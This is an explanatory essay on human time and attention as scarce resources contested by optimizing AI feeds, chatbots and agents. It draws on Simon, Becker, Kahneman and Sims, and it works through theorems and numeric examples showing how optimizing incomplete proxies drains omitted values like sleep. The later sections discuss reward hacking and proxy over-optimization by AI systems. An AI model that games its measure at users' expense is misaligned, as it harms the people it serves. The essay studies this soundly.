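# Human attention, time and trust as finite resources contested by optimizing AI systems

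## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The term "attention economy" refers both to the markets in which products compete for people's attention and to the theory that treats attention as the scarce good in those markets. AI systems now choose what people watch, talk with them and work on their behalf, and developers tune these systems to score well on some measure. The argument is that even if energy and materials became plentiful, a person would still have 24 hours a day and a limited capacity to attend and judge, so such systems would go on competing with sleep, relationships and deliberation.

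Suppose a woman finishes the washing-up at nine and wants to be in bed by ten. On her phone, a video app starts a new clip as soon as the last one ends. A chatbot has answered her question about a holiday and offered to plan each day. Her employer's work agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, has sorted a batch of supplier invoices and forwarded eleven that need her approval. Any of these could fill the hour, but she could also call her brother or go to bed early. The clip, the plan and the sorted invoices cost her almost no money, and making them even cheaper would not give her more time before ten.

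### Simon's lecture

Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology at Carnegie-Mellon University, set out the economic idea behind this scene in a 1971 lecture, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, seven years before he won the Nobel Prize in economics. He began with an example, reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, in which his neighbours buy their daughter a male and a female rabbit and soon there are rabbits everywhere. Simon observed that whether a world is rich in rabbits depends on how much lettuce and grass there is for them to eat. A world rich in rabbits is therefore poor in lettuce, and the lettuce has to go to some rabbits and not to others.

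In Simon's analogy, information takes the place of the rabbits and consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". This scarcity is relative, because attention becomes scarcer whenever the amount of material competing for it grows while people's capacity to attend stays the same.

Simon also claimed that in an information-rich world, "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred ...". He used to suggest that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Suppose the paper costs $2 and takes 45 minutes to read, and the reader values her time at $20 an hour. The total cost to her is $17, of which $15 is her time, and only the other $2 appears in the publisher's accounts. If the publisher adds a supplement, the extra printing may cost a few cents a copy, while every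 reader who opens it spends another ten minutes.

People who buy information systems can overlook the attention needed to read the output. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's story of a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The office replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the staff, including the Foreign Minister, could read everything the new machines printed. Software that writes fluent text at almost no cost widens this gap between how much can be sent and how much can be read, because it reduces the sender's effort but not the reader's.

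Simon was writing about how organizations should design their systems, and his test was that a system saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. He did not conclude that people were being harmed. The newspaper calculation alarmed his friends, but they kept their subscriptions, and he allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs. He also thought common sense protects people from the worst of their surroundings, and quoted his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman.

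One of the discussants that day, the Harvard political scientist Karl Deutsch, objected that attention is a series of operations. As Caulfield summarises him, a person has to notice what deserves attention, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. This correction matters for the woman with the invoices because an hour of clips mostly occupies the early steps, whereas approving payments requires interpretation and choice, and she may run short of the capacity for those well before the evening ends.

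The phrase "attention economy" spread in the 1990s, and its meaning has changed since. Michael Goldhaber, a former theoretical physicist, used it for something much larger than Simon's design problem. His *The attention economy and the Net* (1997), which began as a Harvard conference talk, argued that industry could already make more than people could consume, so effort would turn to getting attention and money would lose its importance as noble titles had. Goldhaber dated his insight to 1984 and listed writers who had independently reached similar conclusions, but did not include Simon. Rishab Aiyer Ghosh's reply in the journal's next issue, *Economics is dead. Long live economics!*, disputed that the old economic concepts had stopped applying. Events have so far supported Ghosh on money. Thomas Davenport and John Beck then brought the phrase into management with a 2001 book. Their summary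 of it in Ivey Business Journal, *The Strategy and Structure of Firms in the Attention Economy*, opens with Simon's sentence, describes attention as a "zero-sum resource" and advises executives on how to win it from customers and ration it among staff. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, studied the companies that sell attention. His *The Attention Merchants* (2016) starts with Benjamin Day, a nineteenth-century publisher who discovered that he could get rich selling newspapers for a penny, and his *Blind Spot* (2019) uses the term "attention broker" for a firm that attracts attention and resells it to advertisers. In Wu's work the phrase has come to describe a trade in which one party earns money from another's time, and most current criticism of feeds and chatbots uses it in that sense.

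### The terms

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that developers optimize a system for in place of what people value. Developers use proxies because they cannot observe what people value. For example, they can count the minutes a person spends using a system in an evening, but they cannot measure whether the evening was well spent.

*Engagement* is recorded behaviour such as watch time, clicks, replies and return visits. Companies use it as a proxy for a product's value to its user, which is often reasonable because people tend to return to what they like. But if the woman watches fourteen clips, the log is the same whether she enjoyed them or was too tired to put the phone down.

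An *omitted value* is something people care about that the proxy does not measure, such as sleep or the call to her brother. A value can be omitted without anyone being hostile or even indifferent to it. An engineer at the video company may care a great deal about sleep and still work on a system whose score contains no term for it.

A *rival use* of a resource leaves less of it for other uses. Watching a video clip is a rival use of a person's time but not of the clip, which millions of others can still watch. Checking invoices is likewise a rival use of her capacity to judge them. Digital content can therefore become more plentiful while human time and judgment become scarcer.

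The *opportunity cost* of an hour is the value of the best alternative use of it. Say a person watches video for an hour in which she could have made a call or slept. If she would otherwise have made the call, the opportunity cost is the value of the call alone, because she could not have done both. Even an hour well spent has an opportunity cost, so having one does not mean the hour was wasted. She is worse off only if the call was worth more to her than the video.

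### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Each person has limited hours, attention and cognitive capacity.
2. Developers optimize AI systems for measures that rise with the hours or attention the systems take, and that ignore the other uses of those hours and that attention.
3. What the systems take comes partly from things that people value more.
4. Neither users' choices nor competition between companies reliably corrects this.
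5. More capable AI strengthens the effect.

Therefore material plenty does not remove the trade-off between what AI systems take and the rest of a life.

Taken literally, the conclusion requires very little of this argument. If hours are limited and their uses are rival, a trade-off exists at any level of wealth. Goldhaber had already made this point in the conference draft of his 1997 article, writing that however many cars a factory turns out, a person with one body can ride in only one at a time. Someone who thinks AI will improve everyone's free time can accept all that. What worries people is the stronger claim that AI systems will draw hours and judgement away from better uses, and will keep doing so in a rich society. That claim depends on premises (2), (3) and (4), and premise (5) adds that the problem will grow.

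Premise (1) is close to conceptual. A day has 24 hours by definition, while the limits of attention are a finding of psychology. *Motivational and Emotional Controls* (Simon, 1967) draws on everyday observation and laboratory experiments to conclude that a person can attend to "only a few chunks" at once. How far training, rest or good tools can stretch such limits is also an empirical question, but the argument requires only that the limits exist.

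Premise (2) has a conceptual part and an empirical part. The conceptual part is that if a score rises with minutes watched and has no term for sleep, a system that gets better at raising the score will take more minutes wherever it can, whether or not they come out of the viewer's sleep. Whether companies build their systems this way is an empirical question, and the evidence is best for businesses that depend on advertising. *Attention Capitalism* (Newman, 2026) reports that Meta and X draw about 90% of their revenue from selling users' attention to advertisers, and Google about 75%. These figures show that the companies have a motive to build such systems, but not which quantity their engineers have told a ranking system to maximise. A company can also have reasons to hold back, such as a fear that exhausted users will leave for good.

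The premise fits the other two products in the evening less well. A company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee earns nothing directly from an extra hour of conversation, and has to pay for the computing. It benefits when subscribers renew, which may or may not go with long sessions. The premise fits the work agent worst. If its developers reward completed tasks, the minutes that the woman spends on approvals don't count toward its score. So for agents, only a weaker version of the premise is defensible, in which the score ignores the attention they take from her. That could still be enough to overload her, though not in the way the feed does.

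Premise (3) is empirical, and people often overlook how much evidence it requires. Newman cites estimates that adults in the United States gave well over 700 billion hours to the products of attention markets in 2016, and that this attention was worth nearly a third of the country's annual output. These estimates don't show what people would otherwise have done with the time. An hour of clips may replace an hour of sleep, but it may also replace an hour of television or of waiting for a bus. To support the premise, a study has to show which activities shrank and, as a separate matter, that the people concerned valued those activities more than what they got instead.

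The standard economic objection bears on premises (3) and (4) together. It holds that people know their own lives. If a woman picks up her phone night after night, the simplest explanation is that she prefers to, and if she didn't, she could delete the app or move to a rival product. Simon's newspaper readers, who were alarmed but kept subscribing, illustrate the objection. But choices made by habit, or at the end of a tiring day, may be a poor guide to what a person would approve of on reflection. In some settings people hardly have a choice, and Wu writes of "attentional theft" from captive audiences. Only data can show how much of actual use fits each description.

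Lawyers disagree about the part of premise (4) that concerns competition. Newman argues that market forces alone did not produce these markets. He says American contract, property, privacy, tax and antitrust law has steered activity towards businesses that extract attention and has let a few firms grow dominant, as when regulators allowed Google to buy YouTube without conditions and courts enforced YouTube's one-sided terms against the artists who supply its videos. His remedies include stronger antitrust enforcement, taxes and hard limits on extraction. Mariani (2026), in *Regulating the Attention Economy*, doubts that more competition is the right aim and proposes user autonomy as the standard for antitrust instead. The worry is presumably that if firms compete by capturing time, more rivals may mean more effort at capture. Newman's account also poses a problem for the argument as a whole,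 because if law created the present arrangement, changing the law could undo it, and premise (4) could then be true of today's markets without being true of a future age of plenty.

The remaining premise, (5), is a forecast. Goldhaber believed that technology could never relieve the shortage of attention because, as he argued in his conference draft, anything able to pay attention would want at least as much in return. Chatbots cast doubt on that reasoning, since they can respond to one person for hours without needing attention for themselves. They supply plenty of something like what Goldhaber called illusory attention, the sense each member of an audience has of being addressed personally. His theory doesn't let us predict whether people who receive it will spend more time with the software or feel less need to seek attention elsewhere. Greater capability could also directly save time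 or take up more of it. A more capable agent might have settled nine of the eleven invoices without troubling anyone, or it might have got through four times as many suppliers by nine o'clock and left her forty-four invoices to deal with.

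## What is fixed: hours, attention and cognitive capacity

Premise (1) lists hours, attention and cognitive capacity together, but they are limited in different ways. An hour is a unit of clock time. Attention is the share of a person's mental processing that goes to one thing within that hour. Cognitive capacity is how much the person can process or decide well in that hour, and it varies with fatigue, skill and tools. An example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973) shows the difference. Two schoolboys spend the same hour in class, one reading a detective story while the teacher talks and the other half asleep. The first has plenty of capacity but gives his attention to the story instead of the lesson, while the second has little capacity to give to anything.

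| | Limited? | Rival? | Storable? | Transferable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Yes, 24 a day | Mostly, though two activities can sometimes share an hour | No | No, though someone else can do some of the work |
| Attention | Yes, because the shares add up to one | Yes, especially between similar tasks | No | No |
| Cognitive capacity | Yes at any moment, but the limit moves | Yes, once tasks together demand too much | Partly, through rest, training and notes | Only its results, such as advice or a checklist |

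Nobody can save a dull hour on Tuesday and use it on Saturday. Cooking on Tuesday can shorten Saturday's work, but it stores the meal rather than the hour. Cognitive capacity comes closer to being storable, because sleep restores it and good notes spare people from thinking through the same problem twice.

### Becker and Linder on hours

Six years before Simon's lecture, Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) had made the same point about the theatre that Simon made about the newspaper, that its cost includes the time it takes. In Becker's model people do not value goods directly. They combine goods with their own time to produce what he called commodities, such as seeing a play or getting a night's sleep. (For sleep he listed a bed, a house and time, and added pills with a question mark.) For each commodity *i*,

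Zᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, Tᵢ)

where xᵢ stands for the goods and Tᵢ for the time that go into it. The time constraint is

T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ = T − T_w

where T is the total time available, 24 hours in a day, and T_w is the time spent at work. Every hour outside work goes into producing some commodity, even if that commodity is only rest.

Money is also limited, since spending on goods cannot exceed earnings plus other income. Becker combined the two constraints by noting that people can turn time into goods by working longer. The full price of a commodity is then the cost of its goods plus *w* times the hours it takes, where *w* is the hourly wage. Suppose a woman can visit her brother, which takes four hours and $20 in fares, or buy a takeaway, which costs $30 and takes half an hour to eat. At a wage of $20 an hour, the full price is $100 for the visit and $40 for the takeaway, a ratio of 2.5. If her wage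 doubles, the full prices rise to $180 and $50, a ratio of 3.6.

The Swedish economist Staffan Linder built *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) on this effect. He argued that growth multiplies goods but not hours, so time becomes scarcer relative to goods. He called the idea of total affluence "a logical fallacy", in a passage that FRAW's review of the book reproduces. Linder expected people to respond by using more goods, spending less time with each, replacing things instead of mending them, and giving less thought to each purchase. He considered this last change quite rational, since the time spent thinking was becoming more valuable.

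His claim is only about relative prices. Becker's analysis shows that a higher wage also makes people richer, so they may want more of everything, including long visits. Becker thought that time-intensive commodities had probably been luxuries on the whole, and he noted that working hours had fallen as earnings rose. People may therefore make more visits even as each visit becomes relatively more expensive. In Marginal Revolution's *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the effect does not harm well-being because it is a by-product of greater wealth. A woman whose wage has doubled can work the same hours, visit her brother as often and have money left over. *Busyness as usual*, an article on the pace of daily life, suggests that much of the scarcity Linder described may be a matter of perception.

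The effects of material plenty depend on how it arrives. If it comes as income that people receive without working, such as dividends or public payments, Becker's model predicts no change in relative prices. People would consume more of most things and work less. If it comes as cheaper goods, Linder's effect appears even at a constant wage. If the prices in the example fall to a tenth, the visit costs $82 and the takeaway $13, a ratio of 6.3. If goods cost nothing, the ratio is eight, which is four hours divided by half an hour. People would then not need to work for money, and T_w could fall to zero. That would free a large block of time, but only once, and the remaining activities would still have to fit into 24 hours.

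Becker also remarked that economists separate firms from households because households keep control of their own consumption time. If firms took control of that time in exchange for providing satisfaction directly, he argued, the separation would quickly fade. A video service that chooses each next clip partly resembles this arrangement, although the viewer can still leave.

### Kahneman's theory of capacity

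In Becker's 1965 model, an hour at the end of a tiring day can have a different value from an hour in the morning, but the model does not explicitly include fatigue. His later paper *A Theory of the Production and Allocation of Effort* examines how long working hours affect fatigue and earnings. Kahneman's book approaches the same limit through psychology. He assumed a general limit on the mental work people can do at one time, with considerable freedom to divide this capacity among activities. To follow a sentence, people need both the words and a supply of what he interchangeably called effort, capacity or attention. When the supply falls short, their performance falters or fails. For example, a driver talking to a passenger will usually break off the conversation while turning into traffic.

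In this theory, capacity varies with demand. Kahneman compared it to an electricity supply. When someone switches on a toaster, the generator burns more fuel to meet the added load, up to a maximum. Similarly, a harder task raises a person's arousal, which makes more capacity available. However, the supply rises more slowly than the demand, so the shortfall grows as the person approaches overload. They also have less capacity left for noticing anything else.

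Trying harder seems to help very little. In a 1968 experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues gave people an easy task and a more difficult one, with rewards or penalties of two cents on some trials and ten cents on others. They measured pupil diameter, which increases with mental effort. The larger stake made a marginal difference in the easy task and none in the difficult one, while task difficulty had a much larger effect. Kahneman described the study as far from conclusive, and ten cents is a weak test of what people can do when it matters. If the result does generalise, a tired person can choose whether to check invoices, but she can't make up for her tiredness by resolving to be more careful.

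### Sims's limit on information

Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton, stated the limit mathematically in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). He wanted to explain why people respond slowly to economic news that is freely available to them. His answer was that a person's actions can depend on the world only through a channel of finite capacity, in the sense in which engineers measure an internet connection in bits per second. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, explain, Sims's original version imposes the constraint

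I(y; x) = H(x) − E[H(x | y)] ≤ κ

Here x is the true state of the world and y is the action a person takes. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the average amount by which processing information reduces uncertainty about x. The constant κ is the most information the person can process. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If x has a normal, bell-shaped distribution, each bit cuts its variance to a quarter and so halves the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error.

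Suppose a woman has two invoices to check. Before she reads them, her estimate of each correct total has a standard deviation of $80. She can process only two bits of information, an unrealistically small number that keeps the arithmetic short. Each bit she gives to an invoice halves her uncertainty about it, so one bit each leaves $40 on both, while giving both bits to the first leaves $20 there and $80 on the second. If losses rise with the square of the error, dividing her attention is better, because 40² + 40² is 3,200 and 20² + 80² is 6,800. But if a mistake on the first invoice does ten times as much damage, the loss is 17,600 when she divides her attention and 10,400 when she leaves the second invoice unread, so she does better to ignore the second. Economists call this rational inattention, because a person who ignores available information may be using a limited capacity as well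 as she can.

Many later models replace the fixed limit κ with a constant cost per bit, which matters for premise (1). Under a fixed limit, a bit used on one invoice is unavailable for the other. If the cost per bit is constant, a person can process more whenever the stakes justify it, so reading the first invoice carefully need not take anything away from the second. Attention in such a model is costly but not strictly rival. The argument therefore needs either the fixed limit or a cost per bit that rises as a person processes more, and Maćkowiak and colleagues consider such a rising cost reasonable in many settings.

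Nobody has a reliable figure for κ. Kahneman reported in 1973 that estimates of human capacity in bits per second varied too much between tasks, and between stages of practice, to be useful. The formula also fits perception badly. It implies that telling whether a display contains 49 or 51 balls of one colour is as easy as telling 10 from 90, provided the two possibilities are equally likely. In experiments, people find the close comparison far harder. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the theory as a benchmark for decisions that people make repeatedly with plenty of information available. They think it fits sudden, one-off decisions less well, such as what to do when the car in front bursts a tyre.

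### Whether attention is one stock

Attention may not be the single, divisible quantity assumed so far. Deutsch's objection to Simon already cast doubt on that assumption, and psychologists have further reasons to question it. Sustaining concentration on a report, picking one voice out of a noisy room and switching between two jobs are different abilities, and Kahneman noted growing agreement that different kinds of selection rely on different mechanisms.

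Kahneman also distinguished two reasons why activities interfere with each other. Together they may demand more capacity than a person has, in which case the interference depends on how demanding they are. Or they may need the same mechanism at the same time. A person has one tongue and sees sharply in only a small area, so she can't hold two conversations or read two pages at once, however easy they are. Kahneman concluded that both kinds occur and that neither a capacity theory nor a bottleneck theory was adequate alone.

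Bruya and Tang (2018) argue in *Is Attention Really Effort?* that Kahneman equated attention with effort without clearly defining effort, and that later researchers rarely questioned this. If they are right, measurements of effort may miss some of what attention involves. For example, people sometimes stay absorbed in a novel for hours without feeling strained.

This criticism rules out some uses of the argument. It makes little sense to add the attention a feed takes to the attention an approval request takes and treat the total as attention lost to deliberation, because the two may draw on different abilities. But premise (1) doesn't require a single common stock of attention. It requires only that particular tasks conflict, which they do under any of the theories. For example, a woman can't read an invoice and a message from her brother at the same time.

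### Four hard cases

Someone who listens to a podcast while cooking for forty minutes does eighty minutes of activity in forty minutes of clock time, unless the time is divided between the two. Becker assumed in a footnote that when one period of time serves several commodities, its cost can be divided among them. Hours are therefore not fully rival, and any tally of how people spend their days needs a rule for overlaps. Strayer (2007) observes in a handbook chapter on attention that limited capacity restricts how well anyone can perform two tasks together. Chopping onions hardly interferes with listening, but when the sauce starts to burn, the cook stops following the podcast. Some activities, most plainly sleep, can scarcely share an hour with anything else.

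A trained accountant may take two minutes to check an invoice that takes a beginner ten. Practice can make some skills almost automatic, and highly trained Morse operators have copied messages accurately while holding a conversation. Other gains come from knowing what to ignore. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day and perhaps looks only at the few items that matter. She may process no more information per minute than a novice, but she wastes less effort on irrelevant details. Both kinds of gain increase the number of good decisions a person can make in an hour, but a large enough pile of invoices will still exceed that number.

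A longer life gives a person more hours in total, but no more in each day. Someone who lives to 100 instead of 80 has about 175,000 more hours, and can therefore postpone many activities instead of giving them up. They could put off learning the piano for a decade, for example, and still learn it. But a longer life doesn't extend the years in which a child is small or a parent is still alive, so the extra hours may come too late for some of the things people most want to do with them.

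Handing a task to a machine reduces the hours the task requires. Becker's example was shaving. In the 1920s men still went to barbers' shops to be shaved, but by the 1950s safety and electric razors had moved almost all shaving into the home, which saved the journey and the wait. The day was still 24 hours long, but shaving took less of it. Becker pointed out that people don't necessarily rest in the time they save. When consumption takes less time, they may want more goods and work longer to pay for them.

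Machines can take over judgement as well as labour. Sims warned in *Rational Inattention* (2006) that a fibre-optic cable cannot replace the human decision-making that turns prices and incomes into actions, but an agent that pays routine invoices by itself makes some of those decisions. Delegation of this kind is much older than software. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes how firms cope with limited attention by dividing labour and by letting senior decisions narrow the choices of people lower down. Managers also use accounting reports to find results that are out of line, and leave the rest alone. An agent that settles most invoices and forwards only the doubtful ones follows the same principle, and it lets one person get more done as long as she can safely leave the settled ones unread.

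### Growing capacity and the goods that take time

The last three cases point to the best objection to premise (1), which is that a person can accomplish more in the same fixed hours. Someone with good training, a washing machine and a capable assistant can do in a day what would have taken her great-grandmother a week. If technology raises effective capacity faster than it raises the demands on people, the fixed clock may matter very little. On this view, the 24-hour limit is like the fixed surface of the Earth, on which farmers have still managed to grow far more food per field.

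The reply is that the comparison fails for goods that consist partly of a person's own time. In Becker's terms, the hours that go into a clean shirt are an input, and nobody minds if they fall to zero, but the hours spent on a friendship are part of the friendship. A program that wrote to her brother every day for her would save time but remove some of the relationship. Sleep is similar. Becker counted sleeping pills among the products that make consumption time more productive, but while a pill may shorten the wait for sleep, eight hours of sleep still takes eight hours.

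Hirschman (1973), an economist responding to Linder, listed activities he considered ultimate ends, including keeping old friendships and making new ones, taking part in public affairs, and pursuing truth and creativity. He thought that people want more of these as they grow richer, and that those who devote a lot of time to them are especially harried. He didn't think affluence alone explained their harriedness, since he would expect them to give up other time-consuming activities to make room. According to *The Harried Leisure Class*, a summary by Living Economics, part of his explanation is that people over-commit themselves to activities that tend to take longer than planned.

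The reply only partly answers the objection. Friendship doesn't require a fixed number of hours, and one good evening may be worth more than three distracted ones. Better tools can also free up time for such goods by shortening other tasks. A woman who no longer has to check invoices at nine in the evening has more time for her brother. But this gain is limited. If she sleeps for eight hours a day, even perfect machines can leave her at most sixteen for everything she wants to do in person, and her brother has to be free at the same time.

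## Why optimizing an incomplete measure drains what it leaves out

Under premise (2), developers optimize AI systems for measures that leave out the other uses of people's hours and attention. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how incomplete measures affect human workers in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If a firm pays by the piece and can count the output easily but cannot judge its quality, workers may produce more at the expense of quality. If the firm secures the quality by monitoring, they may neglect the machines they share. Incentive pay therefore affects how workers divide their attention among their duties, as well as how hard they work.

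Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make a similar argument about AI systems mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They asked when optimizing a system for only some of the things people care about causes harm.

### The model and its two theorems

The model describes the world by L attributes, each a number that measures something a person cares about, such as how much she sleeps. Her utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with every attribute. When C(s) = 0, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute i also has a minimum value bᵢ.

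The person cannot describe everything she cares about to the system, so she gives it a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The remaining attributes are the omitted values. The system then changes the world step by step, always through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this complete optimization and assume nothing else about how the system behaves.

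By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose the world has settled but sleep, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. The system could then reduce sleep slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a measured attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the system had not finished optimizing.

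Reaching a floor may do little harm. If nothing could push a person's sleep below seven and a half hours, she might hardly notice. Theorem 2 therefore gives two conditions under which complete optimization makes people worse off without limit. The first is that, for any level of utility u, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Here this means roughly that no attribute in the set can be extremely high or extremely low, so pushing the world far enough in one direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor for that u. When both hold, complete optimization of any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

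The reasoning resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can raise the score further by lowering the omitted attribute a little more and raising a measured one. Any state that scores this high or higher must have utility below u, so complete optimization ends with utility below u.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. If an hour were worth the same wherever a person spent it, a system could move any number of her hours from sleep to a feed and leave her equally well off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this using sensitivity, which they define as the utility gained from a little more of an attribute, divided by the amount of the shared resource that increase uses. Over-optimization does harm when an attribute's sensitivity falls as the attribute rises,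 so that each further gain in the proxy is worth less and requires giving up more.

### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender, the software that ranks videos or posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely difficult, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

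Suppose the service starts with a chronological ranking, which gives low revenue and engagement quality but high diversity and well-being, say (1, 1, 7, 7). The squares add up to exactly 100, so there is no slack. If the system raises the two measured attributes together and lowers the two omitted ones together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
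|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system at first raises utility from 16 to 20, the highest value the constraint permits, and a designer who checked the results at that point would have good reason to be pleased. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. The last step is the most wasteful, adding 0.14 to the proxy while reducing utility by 1.86.

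By symmetry, any two attributes the designers optimize would end at 7.07 and the others at zero, so choosing a different pair would not help. Optimizing revenue alone would be worse, ending at (10, 0, 0, 0) with a utility of 10.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw from it. They describe it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but the model requires a constraint that rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero. The system still reduces diversity, but the loss is limited because pushing diversity below zero would use up the shared resource instead of freeing it.

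### A day with a feed in it

Hours add up directly, without squares, so a time budget comes closer to the life of the woman with the phone. Say that work, meals and chores take eight hours of her day. The other sixteen go to sleep, the company of other people, time to think and a feed, and her utility is

U = 8 ln(sleep) + 4 ln(company) + 3 ln(thought) + ln(feed)

where ln is the natural logarithm and each activity is measured in hours. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, because going from one hour to two adds as much utility as going from two to four. The weights are invented, but they reflect a person who likes the feed and cares more about the rest. With this kind of utility the best division is proportional to the weights, which gives eight hours of sleep, four of company, three of thought and one of the feed.

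Suppose a system optimized for time spent in the feed increases that time from a quarter of an hour, and the extra time comes proportionally from the other three activities.

| Feed | Sleep | Company | Thought | Utility compared with the best day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.15 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | −1.96 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | −7.35 |

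She gains about 0.65 when her time on the feed rises from a quarter of an hour to one hour, then loses about 1.96 when it rises from one hour to four. These numbers have no natural unit, but they can be converted into time. A day with four hours of the feed leaves her as badly off as losing about an hour and fifty minutes from a well-divided budget of sixteen hours.

At two and a half hours, she is back to roughly where she was at fifteen minutes. Someone who watched only the proxy, hours in the feed, would miss the turning point at one hour and see steady improvement from the first row to the last.

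Taking the extra feed time proportionally from the other activities causes the smallest loss, because for any given number of feed hours it is the best way to divide the remaining time. If all three extra hours came out of company, leaving one hour of it, the loss would be 4.16 instead of 1.96. If they all came out of sleep, it would be 2.37. The loss therefore depends on which activities shrink, and the model cannot show which ones do.

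### How well the model fits

The time spent on something cannot fall below zero, so whether her losses are unlimited depends on how bad it is to have very little of something. With logarithms, utility falls towards minus infinity as sleep approaches zero, which is the situation Theorem 2 describes. But it is equally possible to assume square roots, with the weights adjusted so that the best day stays the same. Four hours of the feed are then equivalent to her losing an hour and ten minutes, and even a feed that took all sixteen hours would do only finite damage. Very little sleep is surely worse than square roots imply, but the body also keeps sleep well above zero, since anyone who stays up long enough falls asleep. The claim of unlimited loss is therefore the weakest part of the model when applied to time. The argument about attention doesn't need it, because a person who sleeps six hours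 instead of eight has still lost something.

A more serious gap is that nobody in the model can leave. The modeled system can bring about any outcome the constraint permits, whereas a real feed gets only the hours people give it. A woman in full control of her evenings would stop at one hour and ignore whatever the system offered next. Suppose she has less control, but would delete the app once her days became worse than they were with fifteen minutes of it. A system optimized for her total hours over the years would then settle just short of two and a half hours a day. Her days would be barely better than with fifteen minutes, although a clearly better day was available. The possibility of leaving limits the harm, but it does not make hours in the feed a good measure. It also protects some people more than others, since an employee usually cannot delete a work agent that the firm has installed.

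Optimization is also rarely complete. Engineers stop when the gains get small, run out of data, or build in other limits. This matters because in both examples the early stages of optimization make people better off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a general version of this in a more abstract setting. They studied systems that designers reward only for outcomes, in a world where the value of one outcome reveals little about the value of others. A sufficiently capable system of this kind ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But even a proxy with very little information can bring an improvement if the optimization is weak enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In practice, developers weaken optimization by stopping training early or penalizing a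 model for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

The result guarantees that a helpful level of optimization exists, but does not show how to find it. In the time budget, the helpful level is whatever gets the woman to one hour, and her usage log does not show which level that is. Weak optimization also gives up whatever good a stronger system could have done. The law suggests why premise (5) might be true, since a more capable system optimized for the same score moves further along the same curve and may pass the peak sooner.

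A system may also care about the right things in part. "Care" is a loose word here, and Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give it a precise substitute. They model an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its developers measure. The system behaves as if each aspect had an effective weight

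w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

where wᵢ is how much the aspect really matters, rᵢ is its weight in the score, and λ is the share of the system's behaviour that follows the score. For unmeasured aspects rᵢ is zero, so their effective weight is always too small compared with the measured ones. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured aspects never get more effort than they would under the true weights, and typically get less.

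Their budget is the system's effort, but the formula also works for the woman's hours. Suppose the score counts only the feed, with a weight of 16, the sum of the true weights. If the system follows the score for a fifth of its behaviour and her real interests for the rest, the effective weights are 6.4 for sleep, 3.2 for company, 2.4 for thought and 4 for the feed. The hours follow the weights, so this is the four-hour day in the table, with four times as many hours on the feed as she would want, even though the system mostly serves her interests.

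### Proxies that track what they leave out

Both theorems assume that at least one thing people value has no effect on the proxy. Many real measures are indirectly affected by the things they leave out. For example, developers might optimize a subscription chatbot to keep subscribers for years. If people who sleep badly or neglect their friends eventually blame the chatbot and cancel, long-run retention depends on sleep and friendship even though nobody measures either.

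Even a crude dependence of this kind helps a lot. Suppose retention gives full weight to the woman's time in the feed but only half weight to sleep, company and thought. A system that maximized retention would then take about 1.9 hours instead of one, and the loss compared with the best day would be 0.28. If the proxy gave those three activities no weight, nothing would stop the drain, and the system would push the feed towards all sixteen hours. Giving an activity the wrong weight can therefore be a fairly small mistake, as long as the weight isn't zero. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the model describes subscription products.

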